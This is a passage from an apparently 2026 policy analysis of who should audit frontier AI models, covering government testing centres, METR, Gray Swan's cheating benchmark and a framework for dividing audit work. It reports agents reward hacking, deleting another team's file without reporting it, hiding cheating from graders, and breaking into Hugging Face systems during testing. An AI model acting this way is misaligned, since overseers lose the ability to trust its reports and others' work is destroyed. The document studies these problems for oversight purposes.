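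Congress could also try to protect the centre by making it an independent agency, whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a serious reason such as neglect of duty. Recent Supreme Court rulings make this protection unreliable. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court allowed Congress to give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In *Seila Law* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not do the same for the single director of the consumer finance agency. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), it let Trump keep two dismissed members of federal labour and employment boards out of office while their cases continued. That September it did the same in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and agreed to consider overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

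In the *Wilcox* order, the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its unusual structure and history. A new AI agency could not easily claim the same exception. Congress might have more room to protect the head of an agency from removal if the agency only tests models and reports the results, because it would exercise less government power than the FTC, but that argument is untested.

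None of this affects CAISSI, which is an office within a department and whose directors never had such protection. But anyone designing a successor should plan for a president being able to dismiss its head. Congress can still write into law what the body must test and when it must publish. A publishing deadline might protect the findings better than job security for the director, because an official who blocked a report would be breaking the law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House in 2026, would at least write the centre's present duties into law.

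### Money and staff

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer describes the British budget as almost six times the American one because it counts $15 million for the centre, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), so the centre's share is about half of one percent.

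The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American one, but Transformer considers the American team's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. The American team's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

Lack of money is the easiest of these problems to fix, though Congress has been slow to act. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's budget to $20 million, the most that House spending limits allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let the centre do much the same work "a little bit better". A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license outside evaluators, but it stalled over a clause that would override state laws. More money would also not remove every constraint, since the much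 richer British institute ran out of time for some of its tests of Astra.

### How much secrecy the tests need

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers might train their models on published tests, deliberately or by accident, as OpenAI suspected with Astra. A detailed account of a successful attack could also help criminals.

The need to keep test questions secret doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how a company can challenge a decision, or how the government chooses trusted partners, because disclosing these wouldn't reveal the questions. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to check for errors.

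The Federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their staff already do classified work, and their contracts restrict outside jobs, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but it would let outsiders check classified work without making it public. It would guard against technical errors better than against political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors.

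### Promoter, customer and opponent

The American government promotes AI companies, buys from them and sometimes fights them in court. The Department of Commerce asks the centre both to evaluate models and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These tasks can conflict, because a frank report on an American model's dangers could give those governments a reason to regulate it. Personal interests can also overlap with government roles. Elon Musk's company xAI signed a testing agreement with the centre in early 2025, while he was leading the government cost-cutting drive that threatened it.

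The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the hardest test of whether one government can play all these roles. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

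The courts therefore disagree about whether the government was protecting itself or punishing a critic, and their rulings concern a supplier's contract, not a safety test. Transformer attributes the removal of Burns partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. This is the best evidence that the hostility affected safety testing. If Transformer is right, the dispute helped determine who would lead the body that tests Anthropic and its competitors.

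The June order against Anthropic's models is harder to interpret. It came from the department that houses the centre, during the Pentagon dispute, and OpenAI's next model got a limited launch instead of a shutdown. The different treatment might reflect a real difference in risk, but outsiders cannot tell without published test results. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

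In the government's defence, its officials did not all take the same position. Transformer reports that the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, while another official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Competing departments can restrain each other, but Anthropic could not have counted on allies in the cabinet.

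Some lawmakers would prefer to move the centre to another department, such as Energy, State or War (the administration's name for Defense). The War Department would be an odd choice because it is fighting Anthropic in court. Energy has relevant national security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Some part of the government will have business with the companies being tested, whichever department runs the centre. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. A company that suspected retaliation could then ask a judge to examine the evidence.

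## The case for and against outside auditors

A developer has a stake in passing its own model, and a government may have disputes or contracts with the companies it tests. Evaluators independent of both are the obvious alternative. They already do some of the most revealing work on frontier models, but in 2026 they also attracted serious critics.

### Who the outside evaluators are

The best known outside auditor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. It now also studies whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Its funding comes mainly from donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies,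 but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them (the units of text by which developers charge for their models).

METR sometimes checks other people's tests. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and a summary of METR's advice to OpenAI on testing the open-weight model gpt-oss. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first real audits in the field, though at the lowest of their four grades of assurance.

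For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence. The report assesses whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them, and covers the agents' means, motive and opportunity to do so. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve which of its unpublished evidence appeared in the public report.

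Other nonprofits specialise, including SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, and Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. The commercial testers include Irregular, the security startup Gray Swan and the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Kalkar and colleagues. University researchers test models too, usually with the same access as an ordinary customer.

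Some outsiders track companies instead of models. In November, AP (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. One of Anthropic's thresholds includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so the public can check the company's judgement against an outside estimate.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only public access, and they typically tested a model once and did not retest it when it changed. They mostly examined models and seldom looked at how companies make safety decisions. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them.

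### The argument, premise by premise

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for outside auditing. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do the auditing. That is no reason to dismiss the case, but it is a reason to go through it slowly. Their argument comes down to this:

1. People outside the AI companies bear much of the risk from frontier AI, so they need to know whether the companies' safety claims are true.
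2. They can't find this out from public information.
3. The companies can't simply publish everything else, because much of it has to stay confidential.
4. The companies' own assurances are not enough, because the companies gain from a good result.
5. Governments can't do all the checking themselves.
6. So independent experts should examine the confidential evidence and report what they conclude.

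Outsiders bear much of the risk from AI. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Developers bear some risk too, since one bad accident can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But they also collect the profits. Brundage and colleagues add that customers and insurers need reliable information for ordinary business reasons. Some insurers already refuse to cover harm from AI because they cannot estimate how likely it is.

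Outsiders can answer some questions about AI safety from public information, but not all of them. Anyone with an account can test how a released model behaves. But a company may use its most dangerous models only internally, or withhold details that would help attackers. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. A reader of a system card usually can't tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

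The break-in at Hugging Face allows a rare comparison, because OpenAI published its own account and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research published another. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's report as mostly confirming what people already knew, with little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. It calls the outside report far more revealing and more alarming, but it also says the report confirmed old predictions about AI, so it is not a neutral review. OpenAI surely had at least as much access to the evidence as the outside groups did, so if the post is right, their report was more revealing because of what they were willing to write down.

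Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential, such as how someone might build a weapon with a model, how to get past its safeguards, and what their users type. They have weaker reasons for hiding the names of outside testers or the contracts under which they work. Brundage and colleagues themselves think companies should publish more than they do. Where publication would do no harm, it costs less than an audit and lets everyone check the evidence. The need for confidentiality therefore justifies auditing only for evidence that really is sensitive.

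Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to doubt companies' own assurances. Safety teams may be pressured to narrow their work or approve a release early, and groupthink may lead members of a close team to keep their doubts to themselves. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where regulators let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Their other examples, Enron and Wirecard, also count against outside auditors, because both companies had them and still collapsed in fraud. Hiring an outside auditor is evidently not enough if the auditor depends on the company for income.

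The weakest premise, as Brundage and colleagues state it, is that government agencies struggle to hire and keep experts and to keep pace with the technology. The UK AI Security Institute has done both well enough to find flaws that developers then fixed, and Brundage and colleagues cite its work as proof that outside testing is useful. They argue more convincingly that private auditors keep any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. The American government's decision to stop publishing its reports on American models shows why that matters. Brundage and colleagues still want the state to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

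If the premises hold, a trustworthy outside auditor with access would be worth having, but that doesn't mean today's evaluators are trustworthy or that anyone would act on their findings.

### One set of tests for rival companies

An outsider can also compare developers with each other, which no developer can do credibly. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

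The results that drew the most attention concern reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a line it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

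| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The test covered 20 models, and the seven with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The two Google models' rates were almost 55 percentage points apart, so a buyer who relied on the company's name could have chosen the one that cheated far more. Six separate system cards could not have provided this comparison, because each developer chooses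 its own tasks and its own definition of cheating.

The exact ranking is less reliable than the large gaps. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five older models on cyber tasks and caught all of them cheating (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the same test, gives cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for OpenAI's three models and 7.8% and 9.1% for Anthropic's two. OpenAI did worse than Anthropic in that test but better in Gray Swan's. Both results can be right, because the models, tasks and definitions all differed. The British testers also found that neither asking a model whether it had cheated nor reading its reasoning reliably exposed the cheating, so any published rate includes only the cheating that graders caught.

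A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is safe. The scenarios are ordinary office and programming tasks, so applying the results to dangerous tasks is partly guesswork. Cawley (2026) quotes the case for a connection in his headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for it. In August, Anthropic's researchers found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face was also reward hacking, since OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test. But that happened during internal testing at OpenAI, whose newest model now has the lowest rate in the table. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but an audit is needed to check how its unreleased models behave, how well it guards them, and whether it keeps its promises, because a comparison of released models can't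 show any of these things.

Keeping the test items private also prevents other researchers from checking whether the questions are fair. If the ranking starts to affect sales, someone will have to audit Gray Swan.

### Five practical objections

METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. Hiring more people is hard. Barnes writes on METR's behalf in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete directly with the labs for talent, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model.

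Brundage and colleagues would let auditors form consortia, hire specialists and automate routine checks. One METR employee found several flaws in Anthropic's monitoring systems in three weeks, so an evaluator doesn't need thousands of people to find a flaw. But METR's 35 people can't continuously watch a company of Anthropic's size, and Gyges is right that anyone who presents METR as a standing supervisor is promising too much.

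A second worry is that audits will turn into paperwork, or will reassure people more than they should. The public believes that a financial audit rules out fraud, but the auditor has promised much less, a difference accountants call the "expectations gap". METR faced this problem early, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described its work as informal pilots and research collaborations. METR was under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

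Auditors also have few settled standards to audit against. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus on how to manage these models' risks.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should choose their own methods and attack a system creatively, as security testers do when trying to break into a network. They also want auditors to state in each report how much confidence it supports, and want its conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and limit every finding to one version of a system in one kind of use. These rules are sensible, but a company can still present a narrow finding as a general endorsement in a press release.

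Outside auditors could also leak confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only those evaluating a model can see what it writes. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions. According to the policy, even denying that they have access to a model can reveal information.

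METR published this in February. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

The risk of a leak grows with every outsider who holds a company's secrets. But companies regularly share secrets with accountants, security testers and possible buyers. The vetting and supervision that Charnock and colleagues propose would reduce the risk for AI developers too.

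Deep audits can be slow and expensive, which is a fair objection to them. Brundage and colleagues admit that some costs will always remain, and that a careful company that bears them could fall behind a careless one. They see this as a reason for most developers to take part. At present, though, rushed audits are a bigger problem than slow ones, because developers have reportedly given evaluators very little time. Auditing less would partly address the delay and cost. Kalkar and colleagues note that one model might both screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may need an independent check. Sharing an audit can also save money, because a hundred customers don't each have to run the same tests.

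Kalkar and colleagues themselves raise the last of these objections. Most plans for outside evaluation concern catastrophes and the models that might cause them. But people are also harmed when organisations use AI to make bad decisions about jobs or benefits, and those decisions depend as much on how the organisation uses the model as on the model itself.

The list of risks that Brundage and colleagues use includes some everyday harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm. They checked it against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier system or didn't cause very significant harm. The second exception assumes the point in dispute, since critics are complaining about harms that experts consider too small. The list also leaves out slow social changes, such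 as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

No evaluator can be good at everything, and an expert on viruses may be unable to judge a hiring tool. The main danger is that a law written to prevent catastrophes will fund only one kind of expert. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers choose which risks to evaluate, which would at least stop evaluators from making that choice themselves.

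### The dispute over METR's ties

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. His choice of METR as an example started an argument about who METR's people are.

The first attack came in the New York Post, where Barrabi's *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (2026) traced METR to leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that uses reasoning to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, objected to the METR chief executive's support for open borders and compared safety evaluators to the "censorship industry" that the group sees in social media.

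Gyges made a more careful case, starting with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR grew out of an organisation funded by the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut that tie, but that it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

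Curi reported two further links. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR also says that it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises that its reports will disclose any conflict it could not remove. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to judge the labs' models.

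An evaluator's opinions about AI, unlike its opinions on immigration, bear on whether it measures a model correctly, because they affect which dangers it looks for and how it interprets ambiguous results. But the critics expect opposite errors. Gyges fears that METR will go easy on its friends, while the Foundation for Freedom Online fears zealots who want power over the industry. They also interpret the same connection to RAND in opposite ways. Gyges sees RAND as a channel for money from Anthropic's investors, and the Foundation sees it as a body funded mostly by the federal government.

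Little public evidence supports the charge of leniency. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in was apparently much more critical of OpenAI than the company's own, even though one of METR's lead investigators had the marriage tie that Curi described. But one report doesn't settle the matter, and outsiders can't see criticisms that an evaluator chose to leave out. For that reason, accountants' rules forbid certain relationships without requiring proof of bias. By that standard METR's reply is incomplete, because the timing of Christiano's appointment addresses concerns about that investigation but not about future ones.

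The problem goes beyond METR. Twelve research organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which calls on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that many of the twelve share funders and that staff move between these organisations, the foundations and the AI companies. The head of Guidelight, one of the twelve, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran a foundation's AI programme.

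In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, is too lenient about family and friends, and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't address an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. To show what the standard could allow, he describes a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there and offers him a better-paid job while he is testing the company's model.

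Rules that would close most of these gaps are easy to write. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) shows that evaluators accept the need for written rules. Brundage and colleagues would add a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. An evaluator could also bar staff from cases that involve a spouse, a close friend or a recent employer. Because there are so few experts, such rules will sometimes exclude the best person for the job, but they are still worth having when the public has to take the result on trust.

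Hiring evaluators from outside the effective altruism community has drawbacks too. Booz Allen and Accenture have fewer ties to it, but they depend on client fees, and Accenture built its evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic. Two evaluators with different backgrounds, testing the same model separately, would be more convincing than either one alone.

### Letting rivals test each other

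In the same month, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. This would immediately solve the shortage of experts, because rivals have the staff, the computers and a strong motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent in 2025 when they assessed the safety of each other's systems, and Brundage and colleagues list this among the field's promising developments.

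People who spoke to Curi thought fierce competition made Musk's version unlikely. A company is unlikely to show its unreleased models, training methods or security arrangements to the firm most able to copy them, especially one across the Pacific. The reviewer may also exaggerate the dangers, because it gains if its rival looks dangerous. Or both companies may tacitly agree to be lenient, because a harsh review would invite another in return. And if every developer has the same blind spot, reviewing each other won't reveal it.

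Peer review among developers works best for behaviour that someone else can reproduce. If one developer finds a way past another's safeguards and shares the method with a third party, that party can test it, so the first developer's motives no longer matter. Outsiders can't test a claim about a rival's security or internal decisions this way, and would have to take a competitor's word for it.

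## Dividing the work between companies, governments and outside auditors

Companies, governments and outside evaluators each have strengths the others lack, so most serious proposals give each of them part of the job. To help decide which part each should do, Stein and colleagues split an audit into tasks that could be assigned separately, looked at who does each task in nine other fields, and drew a set of questions from the comparison.

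### The parts of an audit

Stein and colleagues use "audit" broadly, so the word includes model tests here. In every audit, someone develops the test, someone collects the evidence and someone judges it. For a benchmark, developing the test means writing or choosing the questions and the scoring software. Collecting the evidence means running the model on those questions, which can take a lot of engineering. The judge then decides what the scores imply, whether to run more tests, and what to put in the report.

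An audit can examine a company's governance, its security or its models. A governance audit examines how the company manages risk, including how it assigns responsibilities and what staff would do in an emergency. A security audit examines how well the company protects its models and data from intruders. Model audits include automated benchmarks, adversarial tests in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and studies of the model's effects on users and society.

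Each of the three objects has three steps, which makes nine jobs that different bodies can do. Stein and colleagues define judging as ending with a finding and leave out what happens after an audit, so the decision to release a model is not one of the nine.

### What nine other regimes do

Eight of the nine auditing regimes in the study are American, and the ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. Stein and colleagues rated each field as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven conditions:

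- how badly a failure could hurt outsiders
- how uncertain the risk is
- how much it costs to check a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is
- how rare the auditors' skills are
- how far a few firms dominate the market
- how much attention the public pays

They then worked out which steps the regulator takes part in.

| Regime | Average rating | Steps the regulator takes part in |
|---|---|---|
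| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three |
| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.3 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two of three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Developing standards |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | Developing standards |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Developing standards |
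| Radio devices | 1.4 | Developing standards |

Regulators do more where the ratings are higher. In aviation, checking a manufacturer's claims takes inspections and trials under real conditions, the information falls under export controls, and a failure can kill people who had no say in the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helps write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are much less dangerous, a laboratory can test them without long trials, and there are far too many for a regulator to examine each one. Private auditors therefore collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 federal employees do the aviation work and eight do the radio work.

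The study describes who audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Following an economic theory of organisations, Stein and colleagues assume that an arrangement is effective when the auditor's qualities suit the conditions. Two of their own cases call for caution. Aviation ranks near the top of the table for public involvement but still had the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and rating agencies gave top marks to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An industry's auditing practices may reflect political history or lobbying as much as good design, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics helped shape the regimes they studied.

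The ratings are also rough. The severity ratings come from the British government's register of national risks, although most of the regimes are American, and the rating for medical software comes from an entry on accidents with dangerous goods. The number of Google News results stands in for public attention. Averaging also lets a low rating on one condition offset a high rating on another. The register rates a failure of the national electricity network as catastrophic, but the power grid is in the middle of the table, partly because its cybersecurity gets little news coverage. The study can't show whether grids need more public auditing than they get or severity matters less than it seems.

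For advanced AI, the average could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9. The low end is close to the average for credit ratings and the high end is above the average for nuclear power, so the comparison can't show where AI as a whole belongs. It is more useful for individual audits.

### How the decision logic works

Stein and colleagues would decide who chooses the auditor by how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if the evidence would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or if checking the company's claims takes a lot of work. They would let a company choose its own auditor only where people understand the risk well and the testing procedure is standard. Otherwise, the auditor should be a public body or a private specialist whom a public body appoints.

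Next, whoever sets up the audit has to consider efficiency by asking who already has the staff, skills and access, and who could acquire them at a reasonable cost. The answer depends partly on the number of audits, because a government laboratory might manage a dozen models a year but not thousands of products.

The answers determine who should do each audit. A public body should do critical audits that are few, with appointed specialists where the skills are rare. Private auditors in a market supervised by the government should do routine audits that are numerous. Companies can help collect evidence in every case because they hold most of it, and everyone can help develop the tests.

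Applied to AI, this approach would give governments a direct part in testing models for the gravest risks, especially with gray-box or white-box access. Private firms would do most governance and security audits and run standard benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues would leave even the critical tests mainly to private auditors. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee those auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. The two plans are mostly similar on governance and ordinary security, and the main difference is who should test models for the gravest risks.

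One finding from the cases favours having the government do the early audits. In aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, regulators had continued access to information and used what they learned to write more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors could take over some of the work. Private firms have less reason to share what they learn, so if they did all the early AI audits, a government might never learn enough to supervise them.

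### A test for help with biological weapons

An audit of whether a model would help someone with little training make a known biological weapon is critical for several reasons. The harm could be enormous and would fall mostly on people outside the company. Nobody knows exactly how much a chatbot's advice adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere. A good set of test questions and answers might itself help an attacker. Checking the company's claims also requires biologists and takes weeks.

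Few people have the right skills, and many of them work outside government. Officials may know more about real weapons programmes, and the company can supply a version of the model that does not refuse. Stein and colleagues expected the number of audits to stay manageable, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. The work then divides as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
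|---|---|
| Develop the test | Appointed biologists and government officials, with advice from the company about its model |
| Collect the evidence | A joint team of officials and appointed specialists, with company staff to help run the model |
| Judge the evidence | The public body |

The EU is building something close to this. Its AI Office hired a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission also asks contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and to build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. SecureBio (2026) is developing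 the consortium's biological tests under its second large government contract of this kind, after one from the American centre.

SecureBio works for a regulator, but it also tested OpenAI's Astra, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that the regulator oversees. Stein and colleagues warn that public appointment makes independence possible but does not guarantee it, because appointed auditors often do other work for the firms they examine.

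The American centre has tried a similar split for chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and the company Scale AI built the test and ran about 30 models on it. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but Scale itself explained the results to the press in October.

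Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work further. One of their principles is that "those who set rules do not apply them", so a public body that helped to set the danger threshold should not also decide whether a model has crossed it. Nuclear regulators do both, and so will the EU's AI Office if it uses the thresholds from its own workshops. Separating the roles makes it harder to move a threshold to suit a particular model. But it requires two groups of experts, and governments struggle to staff one. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

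This allocation assumes that there will be few models to test, and it is most likely to change if that assumption is wrong. Scale tested about 30 models, and Gray Swan's public tracker covers 78. If dozens of models each needed a month of expert attention, no government laboratory could keep up. It would then make sense for private evaluators to run a cheap screening test on every model and send only those that score high to the government for full testing. The screening questions would have to stay secret.

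### A check of a company's information security

An audit of OpenAI's claim that it encrypts the stored copies of Astra would test whether a thief could still steal the model. The auditors would search for weak points, try to break in, and see how staff respond to a simulated attack.

Security auditors already do this work in other industries, against established standards such as ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages the security of its information. The methods need less invention than a biological test, and many firms can supply them. This makes the audit less critical on two counts, uncertainty and the cost of checking. Stein and colleagues would therefore give most security audits to private firms under public oversight:

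| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Develop the test | Standards bodies and security firms, with government advice about current attackers |
| Collect the evidence | An accredited private firm, with logs and documents from the company |
| Judge the evidence | The same firm, while a public body checks the firm's work |

This allocation depends on who is likely to steal the model. A commercial audit may be enough against ordinary criminals, but a foreign intelligence service has far more money and patience. Once stolen, a model has none of the company's access controls. The audit report would also be a guide to the company's weak points. If the model is dangerous enough for such a service to want it, severity and sensitivity are both high, which again favors a public body.

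The nine regimes include three kinds of cybersecurity audit, and the regulator's role differs in each. The regulator takes part in every step for nuclear plants, in two steps for defence contractors, and only in developing standards for power grids. "Security" is therefore too broad a category to assign to one kind of auditor. Stein and colleagues allow for this by excluding certain security audits from their private market, but they don't say exactly which ones.

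Governments and private auditors could reasonably divide the work according to the developer's own danger thresholds. A company whose best model has not reached them could use an accredited private firm. OpenAI has concluded that Astra reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, so a government team should carry out at least the test break-in itself. The drawback is that the government would learn how to get into the company. Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, might reasonably object to a test by military hackers. A civilian body would be easier to accept, provided the law barred it from sharing its findings for other uses.

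### How many public staff this would take

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. They compared the size of regulators with the revenue of the industries they audit. The FAA's 1,800 or so auditing staff oversee an industry with about $63 billion in revenue, or roughly 29 people for each billion dollars. At that ratio, American generative AI, which had about $25 billion in revenue in 2024, would need about 720 people.

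Other comparisons give very different answers. The ratio for medical devices implies 100 to 200 people and the one for nuclear cybersecurity implies 1,250 to 2,000, while those for radio devices, accounting and credit ratings each imply fewer than 30. The nuclear figure is especially shaky because it is scaled up from about 40 people in a market worth less than $1 billion. Stein and colleagues concede that revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of work. If AI companies quadrupled their sales without releasing more models, the method would produce an estimate of four times as many auditors.

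Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work each kind of audit would take if the risks were high. For one new model, the estimate for adversarial testing by CBRN experts was 10 to 100 people for a month. Collecting the evidence for a cybersecurity audit would take two to five people for a month, and a set of simple benchmarks would take one to three people for a week. The tenfold range for the CBRN tests reflects how unsettled the methods were in 2024.

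A public body that runs critical tests itself can reasonably plan for hundreds of staff. A body that only supervises private auditors would need far fewer people, with a different mix of skills. More than 70% of the staff who audit medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration are technical specialists, while regulators that supervise private auditors can rely more on generalists.

### Whether the plan fits the governments of 2026

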